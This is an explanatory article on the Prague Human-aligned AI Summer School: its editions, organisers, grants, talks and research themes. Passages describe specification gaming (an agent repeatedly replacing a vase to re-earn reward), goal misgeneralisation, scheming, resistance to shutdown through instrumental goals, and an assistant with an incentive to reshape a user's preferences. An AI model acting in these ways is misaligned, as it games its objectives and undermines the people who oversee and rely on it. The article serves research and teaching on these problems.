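# The Human-aligned AI Summer School of 2022 in Prague

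## What the school is, and its editions of 2018 and 2019

The Human-aligned AI Summer School (HAAISS) is a short course on technical AI alignment in Prague. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and the term also covers research on it. The school first ran in summer 2018 and ran again in July 2019. A third edition followed in August 2022, and the organisers announced a sixth for July 2026.

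Each edition lasts a few days. Participants attend lectures, smaller workshops and expert panels, and spend much of the remaining time in informal discussion or sketching projects together. *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* (2026) is addressed to researchers who want to learn about alignment, PhD students, people who work on machine learning outside academia, and talented students. The organisers assume that participants already understand current machine learning, and they emphasise approaches and frameworks over the newest results. Their call for the fourth edition, *Announcing Human-aligned AI Summer School* (2024), has almost the same wording.

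Privacy Salon's *Human-aligned AI Summer School*, an undated events listing for one edition, recommends that newcomers have a general understanding of the alignment problem, specification gaming, instrumental goals and interpretability.

Alignment is hard because it has to hold as AI systems become more capable. In 2018 the Center for Applied Rationality and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two Californian non-profits, advertised a course of their own in *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*. They defined the problem there as creating systems that reliably do what their users want "even when AI systems become much more capable than their users".

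Specification gaming happens when a system meets its objective as written but doesn't do what the designer wanted. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who taught at the 2018 school, encountered it in one of her own simulations. She rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reached the end and broke. She told Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP (2021) that the agent in her first version kept putting the vase back on the belt and taking it off again, which earned the reward each time.

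An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with many other goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell expected any sufficiently capable system to protect its own existence and acquire computing power and physical resources, simply because these help it succeed at its task (quoted in Taylor and colleagues, 2016).

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained model. Issue 57 of the Alignment Newsletter (2019) contains a useful distinction from software analysis. "Static" interpretability aims to understand the whole model, while "dynamic" interpretability explains its output for a particular input.

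### The 2018 edition

The fullest public account of the first edition is *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, which a participant posted on the online forum LessWrong the week after. The participant tried to reconstruct about fifteen hours of talks from memory, warned of possible confusions, and apologised for leaving some talks out, so there may have been more speakers than the four in the summary: Filan, Krakovna, Abram Demski and Daniel Braun.

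Filan lectured on value learning, the attempt to infer what people value from how they behave. Ambitious value learning aims to infer their preferences over long-term outcomes, while narrow value learning aims to infer only their subgoals and instrumental values. The main tool for both is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function, a rule that scores what an agent does, and searches for behaviour that scores well, whereas inverse reinforcement learning searches for the reward function that best explains observed behaviour.

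Filan discussed two methods. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives every candidate reward function $R$ a prior probability and updates it on what the person did:

$$P(R \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid R)\,P(R)$$

The first factor on the right depends on how somebody with reward $R$ would act. Working that out means solving a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards on the way. Solving one for each candidate reward takes so much computation that, according to the participant, the method does not work in practice. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning selects, from all the probability distributions over behaviour that fit the observations, the one that requires the fewest further assumptions. That distribution is the exponential of a linear function, and computers can approximate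 the relevant integrals much more efficiently.

The lecture also covered reasons not to do value learning. It was still inefficient, and the true reward might lie outside the set of candidates. In real behaviour, it is often unclear what counts as an action (the participant's example is a football game). Perhaps the most awkward problem is that the inferred reward depends on a model of human rationality. A chess player who loses a game may have wanted to lose or may just play badly, and the moves alone are not enough to tell which.

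Standard inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the machine only watches the person. But people slow down and exaggerate when they want to teach. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning therefore uses a game in which the human and the AI are both scored by the human's reward function. This gives the human a reason to teach, which can mean choosing an informative action over the one that would be best if the AI weren't learning from it. A similar set-up, the off-switch game, gives the AI a reason to let a human switch it off. Inverse reward design covers cases where the designer has written an incomplete reward function. The AI tracks its uncertainty about the value of each state, and a risk-averse AI then avoids situations that the designer probably didn't consider.

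Two talks on bounded rationality addressed how people decide with limited information and computing power. Braun's, the more mathematical, introduced a cost $C(A \mid B)$ of getting from a starting point $B$ to a decision $A$, proportional to the Shannon information of $A$ given $B$, $-\log P(A \mid B)$. Narrowing eight equally likely options down to one has a cost of three bits, and stopping at two options has a cost of two. A bounded agent trades the gain from a better choice against the cost of finding it, so stopping early can be sensible. Filan's talk was about planning. People strongly prefer to plan in layers, with a large goal on top and smaller steps below, so they depart from "Boltzmann rationality", the common modelling assumption that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. A program that relies on that assumption will infer their preferences incorrectly.

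Demski gave two talks on agent foundations, the theory of what an ideal reasoner would be. One compared two sets of axioms for decision theory. Leonard Savage's axioms assign probabilities to states of the world and utilities to outcomes. The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms assign both to the same propositions, and an agent's preferences no longer determine its probabilities uniquely. Demski drew a counterintuitive conclusion from this, which the participant understood to be a problem for agent designs that rely on Bayesian updating. By the end, several listeners, including the participant, were confused and asked what the talk had meant. The other talk was a more general one about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

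### A worked example: relative reachability

Krakovna discussed side effects, or changes to the environment that an agent's task does not require. For example, a robot has to cross a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the reward depends only on reaching the far side, the robot has no reason to go around the vase. Inverse reward design may not help, because it assumes that the given reward is correct for the training environment, and a penalty for breaking vases may already be missing there.

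A measure of side effects has to determine what counts as a change, which changes the agent caused, and which of those were necessary for the objective. It also shouldn't count the desirable consequences of success, such as people living longer after a cure for cancer, as damage.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed subtracting a penalty from the task reward at every step:

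$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows. The baseline $s'_{t+1}$ is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The function $d$ measures how far apart these two states are, and $\beta$ sets how much the difference matters.

The new idea was the choice of $d$. First define how easily an agent can get from a state $x$ to a state $y$:

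$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the journey takes if the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma_r$ below 1, a nearby state gets a value close to 1, a distant one gets less, and one that the agent can never reach gets 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$ distance stops mattering and only the chance of ever arriving counts. Number the possible states of the environment $z_1$ to $z_n$. Relative reachability is then

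$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big\{0,\; R(s'_t; z_i) - R(s_t; z_i)\big\}$$

The formula averages how much harder each state has become to reach than it would have been under inaction, ignoring states that have become easier to reach.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the room has ten possible states, five with the vase intact and five with it broken, and set $\gamma_r = 1$. An agent that has done nothing can still reach all ten, but one that has smashed the vase can reach only the five broken ones. Five terms in the sum therefore equal 1, the other five equal 0, and the penalty is 5/10 = 0.5. An agent that walks around the vase can still reach all ten states, so its penalty is 0. With $\beta = 10$, breaking the vase subtracts 5 points, far more than a slightly shorter walk would add. An agent would still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward for the omelette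 outweighed the penalty.

On AXRP, Filan asked Krakovna what happens if the agent can mend the vase. She pointed to the discount, which makes a state count as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there. If $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and a repair adds twenty steps, every state with the vase intact loses about 18 per cent of its reachability, since $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$, so the agent is still penalised more for breaking and mending the vase than for going around it.

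A simpler measure would depend only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. But that penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues showed the difference on a small grid where an agent must push a box out of its way. The shortest route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner, while a longer one leaves it movable, though neither allows an exact return to the starting state. The simpler measure failed with every baseline they tried, while relative reachability led the agent to take the longer route.

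The choice of baseline also causes problems. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, in which the sushi is uneaten, the agent is penalized if the person eats, so it takes the dish off the belt. Comparison with inaction removes this incentive, because the person would have eaten anyway, but it creates another in the test with the vase on the belt. The vase would break if the agent did nothing, so saving it counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent therefore collects its reward for saving the vase and then puts it back on the belt to break. A "stepwise" baseline, which is what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action, prevents this.

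The 2019 revision of the paper has results for each combination, averaged over 20 training runs. For relative reachability as defined above they were:

| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on the belt | fails | passes | passes |
| Vase on the belt, $\gamma_r = 0.99$ | passes | fails | passes |
| Vase on the belt, $\gamma_r = 1$ | passes | passes | passes |
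| Box | passes | passes | passes |

The participant credited relative reachability itself with stopping the agent from putting the vase back. Judging by the table, this is only partly right. With the discount, the agent still put the vase back when relative reachability was used with the plain inaction baseline, but not when it was used with the stepwise baseline. Without the discount, the problem does not arise, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty.

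The participant's summary records two open questions: how exactly to compute the inaction baseline or default state, and how well the approach could work with artificial general intelligence. Both recur in the slides of a later talk, Krakovna (2019). The slides add the question of whether measuring side effects is useful at all if an agent can learn to avoid them from human oversight. They also give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes by default if the driver does nothing, so a stepwise penalty would not count coffee spilt on the seats. There was also a computational obstacle, since the exact measure needs the reachability between all pairs of states, which is feasible in a toy grid but hardly anywhere else.

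This research dates from 2018 and 2019, and Krakovna has since changed part of it. By 2021 she had given up the stepwise baseline because it can penalise an agent for something it should do. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, but once the door is open, the stepwise baseline treats open as the default and penalises closing it. The underlying idea survived in a more general form called attainable utility preservation, which measures an agent's ability to earn many different rewards instead of its ability to reach states, as relative reachability does. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) treats the two as one family of methods, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation.

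### The comparison with AI Safety Camp

The participant had originally put "Camp" in the title of the summary, and one of the organisers replied to clear up the confusion. AI Safety Camp was a different event, due in Prague that October, with many of the same organisers and participants. The organiser described the school as close to an ordinary academic summer school, with talks, coffee breaks, social events and university backing, but little time for participants to do their own research. The camp was "the complement", with plenty of independent research, little structured programme, no talks by senior researchers and no university backing. The organiser thought some mixture of the two might be worth trying one day. Later announcements of the school include project brainstorming, though lectures still come first.

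### The 2019 edition

Much less is on record about the second edition. The Alignment Newsletter announced it for 25–28 July 2019 in Prague, with a focus on "optimization and decision-making" and an application deadline of 15 June. It credited the announcement to Jan Kulveit and others. A week-long workshop on group rationality began in the countryside near Prague on the afternoon of 28 July. Its organisers wrote in *Epistea Summer Experiment* that they had chosen the dates so that people could attend both. Neither notice lists the school's speakers or gives the number of participants.

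## Who organised, paid for and attended the 2022 school

After July 2019, the school did not run again until its third edition in August 2022. The fourth was held in July 2024, according to *Announcing Human-aligned AI Summer School*, and the fifth in July 2025, according to *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* (2025).

The organisers' announcements give no reason for these gaps. The pandemic probably caused the first two, since it interrupted other events in Prague. The June 2022 issue of a local AI newsletter, *prg.ai newsletter #25*, announced the return of a summer school on multi-robot systems after a year off because of Covid. Robotic Day, an amateur competition that Charles University helps to organise, had just come back after two years.

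Jan Kulveit, whom the Alignment Newsletter had credited with the 2019 announcement, was also busy responding to the pandemic. He co-founded Epidemic Forecasting, worked on models of the outbreak, and advised the World Health Organization and the Czech government, according to his profile at MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors.

By August 2022 foreign participants could travel freely again. The Czech Republic had lifted its remaining entry restrictions on 9 April, including the ban on travellers from third countries and the requirement to prove one was not infected. The mask mandate ended on 5 May. These dates come from *Covid info* (2022), a notice for a different summer school at Charles University, held on 1–7 August. That school's organisers still recommended masks in the lecture building and asked participants to test themselves before and during the week.

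### The organisers

Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak led the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS), which was new in 2022. Kulveit had a PhD in physics from Charles University and had studied phase transitions and networks before becoming a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where his subjects included AI alignment and existential risk. Gavenčiak had a background in theoretical computer science and game theory, and had worked at Charles University, ETH Zurich and Google's Zurich office. The group advertised for people at almost every level from master's students to postdocs, and particularly wanted a project manager with research experience.

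Charles University hosts ACS at the Center for Theoretical Study, an interdisciplinary institute in Prague. The center's page on this line of research, *Natural and artificial intelligence*, names Kulveit as coordinator. The other contributors are Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm, Clem von Stengel and Nora Ammann, but the page is undated, so some of them may not have been there in 2022.

The main evidence of ACS's part in the school is that Gavenčiak received the grant to organise it and that the group's host institute was the venue. The public notices from May and June 2022 do not mention ACS, so it is safer to say that one of the group's leaders organised the school than that the group did. Kulveit's role that year is less clear. He had been involved in 2019, and his LessWrong profile, *Jan_Kulveit*, includes the announcement of the 2024 edition among his posts, but the 2022 grant is in Gavenčiak's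 name alone.

### The money

The grant came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on catastrophic risks, including risks from AI. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the fund's spending from January 2022 to April 2023 and lists $110,000 for Gavenčiak to organise the third school, with four days of teaching for 150 participants in Prague. The fund decided on the grant in March 2022, when the Czech entry restrictions were still in force.

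A copy of the fund's grants database lists a different grantee, the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, and a different date, July 2022. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.) The two records may well describe the same grant. The association may have received the money on the applicant's behalf, and July may be when the fund paid.

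ACS also received its own grant. In the first half of 2022, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $425,000 for the group's general support, almost four times the grant for the school. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which published the grant, named the recipient as Epistea z.s., a Czech registered association. ACS could have spent some of the money on the school, but there is no record of whether it did.

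The $110,000 grant was large for the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants over the period, an average of about $37,000. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, and colleagues listed the school only in a table, without explaining the decision, but they gave reasons for supporting other meetings. Bergal thought that retreats had a good record of getting people more involved in alignment, especially when professional researchers came. Caleb Parikh, another fund manager, supported a two-day workshop in Japan because it could bring established AI researchers into safety work and connect them with people already in the field. A school that teaches alignment to machine learning researchers has much the same purpose.

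The school was also cheap compared with the workshop in Japan. Its grant works out at about $730 per planned place, or a little over $180 a day. The workshop received $72,827 and planned to invite around 40 people, or about $1,820 each for two days. Half of them were to be alignment researchers from the United States and Britain, so long flights may explain part of the difference.

The grants for the next two editions were larger in relation to the number of places:

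| Edition | Grant | Planned participants | Grant per planned place |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | $110,000 | 150 | about $730 |
| 2024 | $160,000 | 130 | about $1,230 |
| 2025 | $115,000 | 120 | about $960 |

All three editions were planned for four days, so their length does not explain the differences. A grant may not cover a school's whole budget, so the last column doesn't show what a place cost. Fees or other donors may have covered a larger share in some years than in others. In 2025 the organisers mentioned some additional money for financial support but didn't say where it came from.

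The fund also made the 2022 grant before it raised its standard for grants at the end of that year. It raised the standard because there was less money for projects of this kind. Bergal and colleagues estimated that 28 per cent of the earlier 2022 grants would have missed the new standard. By the summer of 2023 the fund had put on hold roughly the weakest 40 per cent of the grants that did meet it. Travel restrictions cannot explain why there was no school in 2023. Tighter funding could help to explain it, but there is no direct evidence for this.

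### Dates, venue and admissions

The school was due to run for four days, from Thursday 4 to Sunday 7 August 2022, according to *prg.ai newsletter #25*. *Open Thread 226*, posted on 30 May 2022 on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, had announced a three-day programme. This is probably a mistake, because the grant was also for four days.

Privacy Salon's undated events listing, *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, gives the venue as the Center for Theoretical Study, Břehová 7, in the centre of Prague. The listing is almost certainly for the 2022 school. It invites researchers from evolutionary biology, behavioural economics and statistical mechanics "this year", and the Prague newsletter of June 2022 invited researchers from the same three fields. The school also appears in the calendar between events on 31 July and 5 August, which fits a start on 4 August and rules out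 the July editions of 2019, 2024 and 2025.

In June the organisers were looking for students and other volunteers to prepare "the venues", help with logistics and make sure communication in English went smoothly. The plural "venues" may mean that the school used more than one building.

Applications closed on 19 June, according to Astral Codex Ten. Readers who first heard of the school there had just under three weeks to apply, and the organisers then had about six and a half weeks before the opening. For the 2024 and 2025 schools, they assessed applications as they came in. In late June 2025, less than a month before the start, they still had places and asked readers to help spread the word.

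In 2022 the organisers aimed the school at researchers from other disciplines as well as their usual audience. Their notices appeared on Astral Codex Ten, which has many readers interested in rationality and effective altruism, and in the prg.ai newsletter, which covers universities and companies in the Prague AI scene.

None of these notices lists a fee. On Astral Codex Ten, the next item is a rationality programme for teenagers in Oxford, with the remark "This one is free". That weakly suggests that the Prague school charged a fee, but Alexander may only have meant to reassure the teenagers.

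The number of people who attended is not public. The figure of 150 comes from the grant, which the fund approved about three months before applications closed, so actual attendance may have been different.

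## Speakers and lecture themes in 2022

The full programme of the 2022 school can't be reconstructed, but two of its talks are on record. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, gave an accessible talk about AI alignment, and Ram Rachum spoke about getting selfish AI agents to return favours. Both accounts come from Rachum's *Research update* (2022), which he sent to his mailing list a little over three weeks after the school ended. He was new to research and had never been to an academic event in person before.

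Many of the attending researchers worked in fields close to alignment. Some were trying to move into alignment, but there were few jobs. Rachum called this a chicken-and-egg problem and thought the school existed partly to solve it. He also noted, without meaning it as a criticism, that most of the field's conclusions were speculation. Researchers had little data because they were trying to predict and prevent an AI takeover that had never happened, so they borrowed from other fields.

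### Shah's talk

Rachum gave no details of Shah's argument. Shah had been at DeepMind for about two years and also wrote the Alignment Newsletter, which had advertised the 2019 edition. A podcast interview from nine months before the school gives some idea of how he introduced the subject. In the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021), he first discussed what alignment is, then inner and outer alignment.

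Outer alignment is about whether the objective that designers train a system on captures what they want. Krakovna's agent that kept putting the vase back on the belt failed in this way, because her objective rewarded the wrong thing. Inner alignment is about whether the trained system pursues the objective. Training favours behaviour that scores well, and several goals can lead to the same behaviour.

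Suppose designers train an agent on a video game in which it has to fetch a coin, and the coin is always at the far right of the level. An agent that has learned to seek the coin and one that has learned to go right will earn the same reward, so the reward can't distinguish between them. If somebody moves the coin, the second agent runs past it, still jumping skilfully over every obstacle. Correcting the reward function would not help, because it was already right. The designers would have needed to anticipate the problem and include training levels with the coin in other places.

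The podcast also covered mesa-optimisers, trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. If that goal differs from the one the designers trained for, a more capable system will be better at achieving the wrong goal. For the school's 2026 edition, the organisers planned to revisit the classical arguments for AI risk, including mesa-optimisation and scheming (behaving well to pursue a different goal later), and to compare each with a decade of evidence.

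### Rachum's talk

Rachum described how to make AI behave morally as an open question. Designers could reward moral behaviour highly, or add safety controls, such as restricting what the system can do or shutting it down after a bad action. Rachum suspected that neither was the answer. He wanted moral behaviour to emerge among agents that each pursue only their own reward, and he chose to look first for reciprocity, in which an agent treats others well if they treat it well.

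The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, shows why this is possible at all. With the usual illustrative numbers, an agent scores:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting pays better whatever the partner does. But suppose that the game continues after each round with probability $\delta = 0.9$, and that the partner cooperates first and afterwards copies the agent's last move. The agent's expected total is then

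$$\text{always cooperate: } \frac{3}{1-\delta} = 30 \qquad \text{always defect: } 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} = 14$$

Alternating between defection and cooperation earns $5/(1-\delta^2)$, or about 26. So a completely selfish agent does best by cooperating with a partner who reciprocates, provided the game is likely to continue. With $\delta = 0.5$, steady cooperation earns 6 and alternating earns about 6.7.

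The calculation doesn't cover how two agents would learn to reciprocate. If both start out defecting, an agent that tries cooperating gets a reward of 0 for the round instead of 1, so it learns to stop. Two learning agents can easily get stuck defecting.

The prisoner's dilemma also reduces cooperation to a single move. Researchers at DeepMind had therefore introduced sequential social dilemmas, games in which agents can interact a good deal before they settle on cooperating or defecting. In many existing games, including Allelopathic Harvest, agents affect each other mostly through their shared environment. Rachum planned to go further with games in which each agent's actions have a large and immediate effect on what the others can achieve. He guessed that reciprocity would emerge more easily there. In the first planned experiment, agents would try to move away from each other.

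At the time of the school, Rachum had a plan but no results. He had postponed learning the software he needed for simulations with several agents, and he wrote that he should demonstrate the effect in experiments before thinking about artificial general intelligence. He reported that the audience received his talk well. Several people urged him to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for the school, and he started an application that month.

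Even if the experiment succeeded, it would be difficult to extend the result to people and AI systems. In the example above, the agent cooperates because its partner can hurt it in the next round. People may not be able to do that to an AI system much more powerful than they are, and a selfish system would then have no reason to return their favours. Reciprocity could still help among AI systems of similar strength. In *Can AI agents learn to be good?*, a later post for a general audience, Rachum was still pursuing social behaviour in reinforcement learning agents. By then he hoped to use it for interpretability and corrigibility (a system's readiness to let people correct it) as well as alignment, and he was looking for funding.

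### The call to other disciplines

Rachum's impression that many participants came from neighbouring fields fits how the organisers advertised the school. The invitation quoted by Astral Codex Ten includes "inter-disciplinary researchers" in its list of suitable applicants. In the longer version in Privacy Salon's listing, *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, the organisers wrote that they wanted people who would apply their own domain knowledge to alignment, from fields such as evolutionary biology, behavioural economics and statistical mechanics.

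The organisers still expected such people to know deep learning and reinforcement learning, according to *prg.ai newsletter #25*. That must have ruled out most evolutionary biologists. The call was probably meant for the few who had already taught themselves these subjects, or for physicists and economists who knew enough mathematics to follow the lectures.

The organisers did not repeat the call in their later announcements. In *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025*, they were looking for newcomers with strong backgrounds in machine learning, mathematics, computer science "or related fields".

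The PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), also held in the summer of 2022, had a similar aim. It brought researchers from fields like these into alignment research, and the Center for Theoretical Study was one of its partners. It is unknown whether any of its fellows attended the school.

### The research programme of ACS

The organisers did not explain why they chose those three fields, but the plans of the newly founded ACS suggest some reasons. The group wanted easy access to the experts in statistical physics and evolutionary biology already at its host institute, and its research questions also required this kind of knowledge. There is no evidence that anybody taught the group's programme at the school.

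Kulveit, Gavenčiak and Leech (2022), in *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, started from what they called an alignment interface, the boundary between two systems with different goals, such as a developer and its AI system, or governments and AI companies. Most research deals with one interface and leaves out the rest of the world. A typical plan is to align the first very powerful system with its creators and assume that it will then solve the other problems, such as politics. That works if the problems are more or less independent, but Kulveit and his co-authors thought it quite likely that the problems interact strongly.

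They gave the example of an AI system that is good at modelling and persuading people. Suppose ten political campaigns each have such a system, and each system does exactly what its campaign wants. The interface between each user and its system then works perfectly, but voters face ten systems skilled at manipulating them, and any campaign that switched its system off while the others kept theirs would be at a disadvantage. Better alignment with the user would not fix this and might make it worse.

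The group described three projects. The first, on hierarchical agency, is about agents made of other agents, such as a company and its employees or a social movement and its followers, where both the whole and its members have goals. Game theory has good mathematics for agents on the same level, such as two competing companies, but not for the relation between a company and the people in it. Social choice theory covers part of this by studying how to combine individual preferences into a collective one, but it takes those preferences as given, whereas a cult also changes what its members want. Models of markets and traders allow influence in both directions, but only of a narrow kind. ACS wanted a "vertical game theory" general enough for all these cases and considered the lack of one a critical bottleneck for alignment.

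The second project applies the same idea inside a single person. Many alignment proposals assume that the person whose wishes the AI should follow has consistent preferences. ACS used a toy model in which a person consists of several parts with different wants, a shared picture of the world and some rule for combining the wants, such as a vote. Take an invented case with three parts that have to choose between work, exercise and rest for the evening:

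| Part | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | work | exercise | rest |
| B | exercise | rest | work |
| C | rest | work | exercise |

Two of the person's three parts prefer work to exercise, two prefer exercise to rest, and two prefer rest to work. These majority preferences form a cycle, so the question of what the person wants has no answer. An AI assistant that asks about two options at a time can produce any of the three results by choosing the order. If it starts with work against exercise, work wins and then loses to rest. Starting with exercise against rest makes work the final winner instead.

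An assistant meant to satisfy this person also has a reason to change them. If it could persuade part C to adopt part A's ranking, work would win every vote and the assistant would have a clear instruction to follow. ACS expected some apparently well-aligned systems to acquire this kind of instrumental goal, and thought this pressure on people could be dangerous. Filan's 2018 lectures on value learning had covered a related problem, that people don't act rationally on their preferences. Here the preferences themselves are inconsistent, a familiar subject in behavioural economics.

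The third project is about an ecosystem of AI services, none of which is powerful enough to take over. It draws on engineer Eric Drexler's proposal, *Comprehensive AI Services*. Its questions resemble those in evolutionary biology. For instance, competition may push very different systems towards the same form, whatever their designers intended. Patterns that no participant chose, like the contest between the ten campaigns, may also emerge and start to act as if they had goals of their own.

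Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole framing in a comment under the announcement. He thought the interface between developers and one AI system was far harder and more lethal than any other, and required skills that have almost nothing in common with those needed for politics. In his view, putting all the interfaces in one diagram makes progress on the easier problems look like progress on the one that would kill everybody.

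The group replied that the disagreement depends on whether AI progress is continuous. If abilities rise smoothly, no single system gains a decisive advantage, because the rest of the world remains stronger and will fight back. Companies and governments will also have handed much of their work to AI by then, so relations between many systems will matter a great deal. Another commenter objected that this combined several assumptions that could be true or false independently, including slow progress and the possibility of building AI that is too weak to be dangerous but strong enough to help with alignment.

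This objection seems right. Slow progress makes the interactions between institutions and AI systems more important, but it doesn't by itself make any one system easier to align. The programme is therefore easier to defend as an addition to technical work on single systems than as an alternative to it. Another commenter warned that economists have long used game theory to study the relations between firms, managers and employees without finding simple solutions. ACS may have underestimated how hard a general theory would be. In November 2024, a follow-up post still called hierarchical agency a missing piece in AI alignment.

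### Themes of the later editions

The next three editions all kept interpretability and systems of many interacting agents as topics, although the emphasis shifted. In 2024 the multi-agent topic was mainly about whom an AI should be aligned to when many people have a stake in it, and by 2026 it was about how to align a whole civilisation after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Alignment theory was a topic of its own in 2024, and the 2025 programme included theories of agency as well as bounded rationality, a subject of the 2018 lectures. Much of the newer material is about language models. The 2024 edition covered methods for aligning them, such as training on human feedback, and the 2026 edition covered what companies now do after a model's initial training, including shaping its character. In 2025 the organisers added strategy, the economics of AI and gradual disempowerment,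 the risk that people lose influence bit by bit without any sudden takeover. *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* lists Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic among that year's speakers. For 2026, Gajdova, Gavenčiak, Kovařík and Kulveit announced another new topic, representational alignment, which is about whether capable systems come to represent the world in similar ways.
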